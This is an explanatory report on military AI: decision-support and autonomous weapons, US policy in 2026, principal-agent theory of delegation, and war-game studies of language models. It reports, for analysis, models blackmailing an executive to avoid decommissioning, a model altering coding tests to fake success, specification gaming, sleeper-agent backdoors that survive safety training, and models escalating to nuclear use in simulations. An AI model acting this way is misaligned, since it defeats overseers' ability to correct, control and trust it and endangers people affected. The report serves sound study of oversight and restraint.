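# Restraining military AI: narrow systems, human oversight, institutional controls and signals to adversaries

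## What militaries delegate to AI and what counts as restraint

Military AI is software that does military tasks which used to need human perception or judgment, from sorting intelligence to guiding weapons. Armed forces had it well before the current boom. By the 1990s the US military was planning the movement of people and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to pick out possible targets in surveillance data. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, gives this history along with an estimate of world military spending on AI: $9.2 billion in 2023, twice the year before, rising to $38.8 billion by 2028. That forecast already looks low. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for a single organisation,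 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. (The group buys drones, so the two figures may not count the same things.)

Militaries delegate to AI when they give a machine the power to act or judge on their behalf. How much they delegate depends on which parts of an attack the software performs.

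### One attack, step by step

In an attack, someone detects an object, identifies it, decides whether and how to attack it, strikes, and assesses the damage. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, works through an invented case that covers the first three steps. Analysts ask a system to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military traffic. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. New intelligence then shows that the target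 is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only what is already in position, but the one munition available there has a larger blast radius, so the system recalculates the expected civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added risk to bystanders.

The memo's example ends there, before anyone fires. In the fourth step, a pilot might release the weapon, or a drone might find the vehicles by itself. In the fifth, an analyst or a program compares images from before and after the strike.

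The software in this story is a decision-support system: it analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. It did most of the detecting and identifying and drafted the decision. The commander chose among options the software had already selected, and a vehicle it ranked far down the list may never have come up for discussion. Annett and Giordano, writing from the US National Defense University, similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that commanders increasingly exercise judgment on a machine's priorities and see less of the unfiltered situation.

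An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools. Older decision-support software answers a fixed type of query, whereas an agent can work out which databases to search and in what order, and use each result in the next search. In the vehicle case, agents combined the sources. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the same work inside a headquarters, where AI combines intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions in minutes instead of days. If the agent's output goes only to an analyst, a person still decides what to do. If the agent can also send orders to a drone, it pauses for human judgment only if someone has built that step into the system.

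An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. A person still decides whether, where and when to launch the weapon, but it identifies and chooses the targets it strikes, so no person decides to attack a particular vehicle.

The two halves of that list are less distinct than they sound. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, which have escaped scrutiny on the assumption that they leave human judgment intact. The CSIS paper argues that the directive's test concerns what the human does, not what the system is made of, so software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones with no operator involved should count as an autonomous weapon just as much as the drone does. On that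 reading, removing the approval step from the vehicle case would turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon, even if the sensors, model and bombs stayed the same.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in terms of a "loop" of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving its actions or watching to stop them.

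The war in Ukraine shows why armed forces want to move people from the first position to the second. CSIS reports that drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, but hitting one target with one small drone typically takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decision. Each drone also needs a continuous radio link, and most crash or drift off course if the link is jammed or they fly behind a hill. A drone that can finish the attack on its own needs fewer people and no link.

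It is unclear how far Russia has got with autonomous weapons. CSIS calls its V2U drone fully autonomous, but also says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians without human involvement.

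The loop terms describe a person's place at one step, but are easy to misapply to whole systems. In the vehicle case, the commander was in the loop for the strike, but arguably nobody was in the loop when the software sorted thousands of signals into a short list.

### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one kind of task. Engineers build one by collecting labelled examples, such as images of armoured vehicles, and training a model to reproduce the labels. The model may be excellent at finding armoured vehicles, but it cannot read an intercepted message. The original Project Maven software was a narrow system.

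A general system handles many kinds of task. The main examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which the Belfer Center paper calls by the common term "foundation models". Developers train such a model on a huge and varied body of data, without a single use in mind, and users then describe the task in ordinary language. Changing the task requires a new instruction and a connection to new data, whereas a narrow system would need a new training set. Much military work consists of text, including intelligence reports, orders, supply requests, legal reviews and computer code, so the same model can summarise intercepts and draft a logistics plan. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Smaller states also gain, because they can license a model that they could not afford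 to train.

An AI system's generality is separate from its autonomy. A missile that homes on radar transmitters runs very narrow software, but it may still select its own target. A chatbot that drafts leave requests is very general and has no control over weapons. Generality still affects how hard a system is to restrain, because a narrow system is limited partly by its design, while a general model has few built-in limits and someone has to add them.

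### The position in late 2026

The US is deliberately moving quickly. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, ordering the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Two of the seven "Pace-Setting Projects" at the core of the strategy are Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Swarm Forge, which pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", a demand at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.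 Hegseth also judged that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its users intended.

The Maven Smart System is the best measure of how widely military AI is used. Palantir, a software company, now supplies the system, which grew out of Project Maven and combines data from many sensors and intelligence sources to speed up targeting. It is no longer purely narrow, since it reportedly includes Anthropic's Claude, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. A senior official told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, added that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day.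 That figure is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show how many of the targets the software proposed, how long anyone looked at each one, or how many were what the analysts believed them to be. An algorithm reportedly identified the school that a US strike hit in Minab.

Use of Maven keeps spreading. Stanley says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland signed a contract for it the next month (Adamowski (2026), *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

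Language models have reached far more people, mostly for office work. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that gives staff access to commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon cleared ChatGPT only for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), but Hegseth's strategy calls for leading models at every classification level.

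On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. New combatant commands are rare. The US has 11 and created the last one, Space Command, in 2019, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The new command is not yet fully set up. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. The command also needs authorisation from Congress, though the memo's two signatories wrote that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not give it. The approved mission refers to "scalable, cost-effective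 unmanned capabilities", a category much broader than autonomous weapons because it also includes drones flown remotely by a pilot.

Other states are on similar paths, though less is public about them. In 2020 China's leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as part of its plan to modernise the army by 2035, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, as the Belfer Center paper notes. Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 it became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military models on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the US, whose technology it already relies on, Cole and Wilkinson write. Israel has used two targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel,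 that draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Human rights organisations accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, partly through its reported use of Lavender, but Israel denies the accusation.

### Three families of restraint

Restraint here means a deliberate limit on what military AI is able to do, is allowed to do, or is allowed to do without a person involved. This excludes the many limits that nobody chose, such as the shortage of secure computing power that Pentagon officials complain about. The shortage surely slows them down, but they are asking Congress for money to end it.

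Proposals for restraint fall into three families. The first narrows the system. In the vehicle case, the commander's staff might let the software propose only military vehicles, inside one map square, for six hours, with no connection to any weapon. The second adds human oversight, by requiring the commander to approve every strike or by giving an officer a live view and a means of stopping the attack. The third adds institutional controls, such as tests before the army fields the software, a legal review, records that investigators can read afterwards, and contract terms in which the supplier rules out certain uses. Institutional controls mostly work before or after an attack, whereas the other two have to work during it.

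Every restraint has drawbacks. With the vehicles about to drive away, each minute the lawyer spends on the new blast estimate raises the chance that the target escapes. Requiring a person to approve the strike also makes the drone depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Hegseth's strategy treats several institutional restraints purely as obstacles. Its list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, certification, and the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network. Whether that is right depends on how many failures those procedures catch, how bad those failures would have been, and how long the procedures take.

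Restraint in military AI also affects how adversaries interpret a state's actions, but only if they know about it. If a drone crosses a border and destroys a radar station, and the other side believes that an officer approved the strike, it will treat the strike as deliberate and respond to the intention behind it. If it believes that the drone chose its own target, it may suspect a malfunction and could reasonably respond quite differently. Adversaries will find it hard to know which is true, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a government can claim to require approval when it has no such rule.

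## How delegation to an AI system goes wrong

Since the 1960s economists have studied delegation as the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. A homeowner who hires an electrician is a principal, and so is a commander who asks software for a list of targets. In this sense, an agent can be a person, a firm or any kind of software, not only an "AI agent".

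Harnly's *More Isn't Always Better*, a study from the US Air Force's Air University, explains the theory with everyday cases such as a homeowner hiring an electrician. The two have different aims because the electrician earns more from a bigger job. Before the work starts, the homeowner can't verify how skilled the electrician is, a problem economists call hidden information or adverse selection. Once it has started, the homeowner can't tell whether the wiring inside the wall meets the building code, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard. The difference in aims would do little damage if the homeowner could see everything, and if the aims matched, the homeowner would only have to worry about honest mistakes.

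### Soldiers as agents

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied principal-agent theory to civilian control of the armed forces in his book *Armed Servants* (2003). Elected civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Officers know more about fighting than civilians do, secrecy rules hide some of that knowledge, and civilians rarely observe battles. Harnly notes that governments therefore judge readiness by indirect measures such as training exercises and weapons purchases.

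In Feaver's terms, the military is "working" when it does what civilians want and "shirking" when it does not. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of the value of Feaver's book for African democracies, explains that even officers who work hard toward a goal are shirking if civilians did not choose it. Officers may also exaggerate the cost of an operation they want to avoid, delay carrying it out, or leak to the press. Feaver counts shirking as a failure even when the officers' judgment is better, because in a democracy civilians "have the right to be wrong".

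Civilians can monitor the military by narrowing what they delegate, offering more autonomy as a reward, choosing officers carefully, listening to outsiders such as journalists, holding audits and hearings, or taking authority back. They can also punish shirking with budget cuts, forced retirement or military courts. In Feaver's account, officers also consider whether civilians would dare to punish them, whereas economists usually assume that punishment follows automatically once the principal discovers shirking.

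*Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) recounts that President Truman, though unpopular, fired General Douglas MacArthur, a national hero, and that for the rest of the Cold War officers expected defiance to be punished. In Owens's account, that expectation had faded by the 1990s, when President Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the military and Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was popular and politically skilled. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) treats both MacArthur's conduct in Korea and Powell's blocking of Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly as clear cases of insubordination.

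### When the agent is software

Some of these methods work on software. A commander can narrow a program's task, audit its output or switch it off. But the threat of punishment can't deter a targeting program, because it has no rank, pension or liberty to lose, as an officer tempted to defy an order does. Developers can retrain a model after it fails, but the prospect of retraining does not make the current version behave more carefully.

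Threatening an AI system with decommissioning, the nearest equivalent to threatening a person with dismissal, might even backfire. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave leading models access to a simulated company's email. When an executive planned to decommission them, the models regularly threatened to reveal his affair to stop him. The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was contrived, and models in real use have so far behaved less badly than models in experiments.

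In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that incentives, monitoring or enforcement will work well on AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and act faster and on a larger scale than any employee could.

Delegation also makes errors more uniform, because copies of one model make the same mistake when they receive the same inputs, while human officers make different ones. CNAS warns that if a single model dominates national security work, misalignment in it becomes a single point of failure. The paper advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers.

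It is also impossible to read a model's objective directly. An officer's likely motives are familiar, and engineers can trace the rules in conventional software line by line. A neural network learns from data, and its behaviour comes from the interaction of up to trillions of numerical parameters. Evaluators have to infer its objective from its behaviour, which makes misalignment hard to detect because two objectives can produce identical behaviour in every test evaluators have run.

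It can also be hard to say who has delegated what to whom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that AI agents may come to act for other AI agents, whose objectives are unknown. A principal may also delegate more authority than the organisation chart shows. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which is held by whoever controls the information and the options. In the case of the concealed vehicles, the commander had the formal authority, but the program that ranked the targets had much of the real authority.

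### How much misalignment a commander can afford

A simple model shows when delegating to a misaligned agent is still worthwhile. Suppose a brigade's daily need for ammunition averages 20 truckloads with a variance of 16, so it typically falls about 4 truckloads above or below 20. A logistics program can measure each day's need, but headquarters can't. The loss from sending the wrong number is the square of the error, so an error of 2 gives a loss of 4 and an error of 10 gives a loss of 100. The error is squared because one large mistake does more harm than several small ones.

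If headquarters decides for itself, its best choice is to send 20 truckloads every day. Its average loss is then the average squared distance from 20, which is the variance, 16. The program knows the need exactly, but its developers rewarded it too heavily for avoiding shortages, so it always sends *b* truckloads too many. Delegating costs *b*² every day. Headquarters should delegate if

*b*² < variance.

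A bias of 3 passes, because 9 is less than 16. A bias of 5 fails, because the loss is 25 and headquarters would do better to ignore the program and send 20. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) reaches a similar condition in a richer model, where the alternative to delegating is to ask the agent for advice. The principal should hand over control as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The paper also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An approval step can therefore do harm, but this result concerns agents that anticipate the veto when they make their proposals, which most targeting software does not do.

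A constant bias is the easy case, because someone will eventually notice the three spare trucks and subtract them. Suppose instead that the program sends 1 truckload too many on 90% of days and 12 too many on the other 10%. The expected loss is

0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 12² = 0.9 + 14.4 = 15.3,

which barely passes. If the bad days rise to 11%, the loss is 16.7 and the program fails. Nearly all of the loss comes from the rare large divergences. An evaluator who looked only at the average bias, 2.1, would square it, get 4.4, and approve the program without a second thought.

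Human agents can show the same pattern. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) models conflicts of interest that change with the circumstances. In one example, a manager agrees with the chief executive about which subordinates deserve a bonus but can't bring himself to fire anyone.

Tests may easily miss the bad days. If the true rate of bad days is 11%, 20 independent trials have about a one in ten chance of including none, and telling 11% from 10% with any confidence takes thousands of trials. These figures also assume that trials resemble war. If the program sends 12 extra truckloads only when the enemy jams the supply reports, even a million trials without jamming will not reveal it.

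Hegseth's judgment that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment has the same form as this rule. It could well be right for a particular system, but that depends on how often the system diverges badly in combat, and peacetime testing gives only a rough estimate of this.

The rule also depends on the variance, which nobody knows in a new kind of war. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the principal knows how often each situation will arise, and judge every rule by its worst case. In their model, the right answer lies between 0 and 1. Full delegation leads to a loss of *b*², the square of the agent's bias, while the best fixed choice, one half, leads to a loss of at most 1/4. Without randomness, the principal can do no better than to delegate fully when the bias is at most one half and not at all when it is larger.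 Varying the agent's limits at random does better. With a bias of one half, for example, the principal can fix the answer at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent pick anything from 1/2 to 1, which cuts the worst-case loss from 1/4 to 3/16. Armed forces are unlikely to set their operating limits at random, but if they have a fair idea of what to expect, ordinary limits work well. Earlier research on delegation found that, under fairly general conditions, the best rule lets the agent choose freely within a fixed range.

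All these models concern a single type of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares delegating decisions of one type with delegating every decision that might arise. The paper proves that universal delegation is rational only if the principal, on learning what the agent believes and values, would come to share its preferences. In practice, this requires near-perfect alignment. Delegation in one context can tolerate much more misalignment, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they resent. This is a reason to prefer narrow systems, and not to give a general AI agent authority across a headquarters because it succeeded at one job.

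Herrmann and colleagues add a consideration missing from the ammunition example, which they call reach. A capable agent improves existing decisions but also creates new ones. A staff that used to find a handful of targets a day and now receives hundreds has to make choices it would never otherwise have faced. Some of the new targets will be valuable, but others may be marginal.

### Learning the wrong objective

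One of the two main ways misalignment can arise in training is specification gaming, in which the system earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects using feedback from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Similarly, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests on a coding task so that it appeared to have succeeded, even after being told not to.

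Suppose developers reward a military targeting program whenever an analyst approves its proposal. The developers want valid targets, but training would favour whatever makes a proposal look convincing, such as a high confidence figure or a long list of sources, whether or not the target is real. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes, also observes that a system will often push whatever its designers forgot to include to an extreme value. If a program's score counts targets destroyed but leaves out civilian deaths, nothing in its training steers it away from a strike in a crowded street.

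The other route is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the training conditions don't distinguish the intended objective from something that happens to accompany it. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge as competently as before. It had learned to go right, and testing on the old courses could not have revealed the difference.

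Military training data contain many such coincidences. If every radar that switches on in the training exercises belongs to the enemy, a drone may learn to attack any active radar, and the error would show when a friendly battery first switched its radar on. CNAS worries about a subtler case, in which a system trained for tactical success ignores the risk of escalation. A system that understands what its users want, as the largest language models may, could also conceal that it is pursuing a different goal, which would make every failure described here harder to detect.

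### Unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception

A system with the right objective can still fail when conditions change. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error in its software that grew as the battery ran. US government auditors found that the battery had been running for about 100 hours, much longer than its designers had planned for. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, contributed. According to War on the Rocks (2026), crews trusted the automated threat classification over human observations that contradicted it.

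Engineers could trace the 1991 error to a specific calculation and correct it, but a trained model has no single line of code to fix. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a targeting algorithm from one theatre will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that operators can't reliably spot these errors as they happen. The confidence is a large part of the danger, because a program that reported low confidence on new terrain would at least prompt someone to look again.

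CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use because war often exposes systems to unfamiliar conditions. The paper gives another reason that applies to commercial language models, which developers train to be helpful, honest and harmless. Military work requires secrecy, deception and force, but only with proper authority. Teaching a model to deceive an enemy but never its own commander is harder than teaching it not to deceive at all.

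An enemy can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions by corrupting the data from which a model learns, feeding it misleading inputs or jamming its sensors, as Americans for Responsible Innovation warns. The best evidence so far comes from laboratories. CNAS describes how Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then act harmfully. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. An enemy who planted similar behaviour in a targeting model could choose when it failed, perhaps by painting a marking on its own vehicles that made the software ignore them. That would be harder than it sounds, because the enemy would first need access to the training data. Deceiving the sensors from outside needs no such access, and armies have long used decoys to fool scouts.

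### Fast interaction between opposing systems

Two systems can each work as designed and still produce a disaster together. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs in the United States reacted to one another's sales so quickly that the Dow Jones share index was almost 1,000 points down at its lowest, though it recovered most of the loss within the hour. According to US regulators, an automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped stop the slide.

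A military equivalent might begin with two drones from opposing sides patrolling a disputed border. One turns sharply to avoid a collision. The other's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and switches on its targeting radar, and the first side's air defences treat the radar as hostile and fire. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although no leader intended it. Neither army can test for this outcome in advance, because neither has the other's software. There is also no equivalent of an exchange that could pause both sides for five seconds. Language models have also shown a tendency to escalate in simulated war games.

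Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect the problem to grow as more kinds of AI systems and people interact, though they call this part of their analysis speculative. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, raised the concern as early as 1960. He wrote that when machines act too fast for anyone to intervene, people need to make certain beforehand that the goal they have built in is "the purpose which we really desire".

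### Why greater capability helps with some failures and not others

Better models fix unreliability, but they can leave bias in place. Suppose the ammunition program sends 2 truckloads too many on average and also makes random errors with a variance of 9. Its expected loss is the squared bias plus the variance, 4 + 9 = 13. A more capable version with the same bias but a variance of 1 has an expected loss of 4 + 1 = 5.

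Greater capability does not reduce the bias, however, and may increase it. If the better version also learns to earn more reward by overfilling the depots, and the bias rises to 4, the loss becomes 16 + 1 = 17. Headquarters would then be better off without the program, even though the program now estimates the brigade's needs almost perfectly. In experiments, Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022), whom Kolt cites, found that more capable agents often scored higher on a badly specified reward and lower on the true objective. CNAS similarly notes that if a targeting system has learned to target the wrong things, greater capability may only make it better at finding them.

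Errors caused by misalignment also tend to accumulate, whereas random errors partly cancel. An unreliable logistics program wastes some fuel, but a misaligned one errs in the same direction every day and could leave a whole front short of fuel over a campaign. Greater capability also raises the stakes because commanders give better systems more access. Analysis software becomes more useful with more data, and planning software becomes more useful with a direct link to the units that carry out the plan. Kempkey and colleagues think it plausible that armies rushed by war will field less aligned systems if alignment reduces speed or performance.

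More capable models are not necessarily more misaligned. CNAS reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic models combined new capabilities with pronounced reward hacking, but that their successors were both more capable and better behaved. Progress on alignment sometimes keeps up with capability and sometimes lags, so a buyer can't infer a model's alignment from its capability.

### Whether people are any better

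Defenders of military AI can reply that people already fail in all these ways, and more often. MacArthur pursued his own objective. US officers in Vietnam inflated the body counts their superiors used to measure progress, which is a form of specification gaming. Soldiers misjudge unfamiliar terrain, fall for decoys, and get tired, frightened and angry. People also don't reliably catch a machine's mistakes. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight corrects errors less well in a crisis, when time is short and information incomplete, than in calmer settings.

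Much of this is true, but to know whether people fail more often than software, researchers would have to compare their error rates on the same military tasks under realistic conditions. There is little public evidence of this kind. The claim is most plausible for narrow, repetitive jobs with quick feedback, such as sorting images of vehicles, where developers can measure errors over thousands of cases.

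The harm from errors depends on whether they happen together as well as how often they happen. Suppose 100 air-defence batteries face a raid. If officers make the decisions, each errs independently 5% of the time. If copies of one program make them, the program errs in only 2% of raids, but then it errs at every battery. The officers make 5 errors per raid on average and the program makes 2. But if the loss from a raid equals the square of the number of errors, the officers' expected loss is about 30, because their number of errors is usually close to 5, while the program's is 0.02 × 100² = 200, nearly seven times as much.

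The example somewhat overstates the advantage of relying on people. Officers share doctrine, training and intelligence reports, so their mistakes are not really independent. Copies of an AI system are also easier to correct, since developers who find a flaw can fix every copy at once, whereas retraining thousands of officers takes years. But developers have to find the flaw first, and the sleeper-agent experiment shows that a correction can appear to work while the fault remains.

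## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Little is publicly known about the advice language models have given real commanders, so most of the evidence on how they handle decisions about war comes from simulations. Researchers describe a crisis to a model, assign it the role of leader or adviser, and record its choices.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of a single model ran eight invented countries. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from a neutral start, ten times after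 an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

Each action had an escalation score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. Every model's average was above zero after the first turn, and none fell significantly afterwards. GPT-3.5's average rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. But a score above zero is weak evidence of aggression, because on this scale a country needs two de-escalating actions to cancel one act of posturing and thirty to cancel a nuclear strike.

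In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base did so in about 7%. One justification in GPT-4-Base's output was "We have it! Let's use it." In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted these jumps.

Unlike Rivera and colleagues' study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. In its war game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Partway through, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game 80 times for each set-up, writing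 out a whole team's discussion each time. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

Compared with the experts, all three models more strongly favoured holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more strongly favoured using the AI weapon for targeting. Simulated discussion made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive and brought them closer to the experts' score, which suggests that they were less aggressive than the experts when Lamparth and colleagues asked for a decision without it.

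Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. Adding the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though they included avoiding escalation, possibly because protecting American lives ranked higher.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

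Payne reports that 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing.

Accounts of the 95% figure differ. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies it to use. Payne's paper gives 95% both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon. The count of use may be a little too high because it appears to include every action at or above a tactical strike on the escalation ladder, and some of those higher steps are only threats. Axios also reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the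 time after nuclear use. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear actions, including threats, and the rate for actions at or above a tactical strike is 18%.

How much we can infer about the models from these numbers depends on the rules, which Payne sets out in the appendices. A side that acted more aggressively than its opponent gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded nuclear use. The briefings also discouraged retreat. In one scenario, the leader read that allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation".

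Accidents also pushed the games toward escalation. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of landing one to three steps higher on the ladder than intended, never lower, and the opponent could not tell that the jump was unintended. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from such accidents. Conceding was nearly always a losing move under these rules, so the absence of concessions may be less puzzling and alarming than Payne suggests. People might have avoided conceding too, but Payne ran no games with human players to test this.

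The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain the differences. In the scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in games with a deadline. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne plausibly concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and become dangerously aggressive in another. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent enemy first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, so the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story, as Payne acknowledges.

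### The CSIS benchmarks

A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to many models and can be run far more times than a long game. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by CSIS researchers, is a general benchmark on foreign policy. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the other models. Models also often gave China and Russia less forceful advice than they gave the United States and Britain.

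Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) followed with *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which uses 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them crises. They expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences to the story. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

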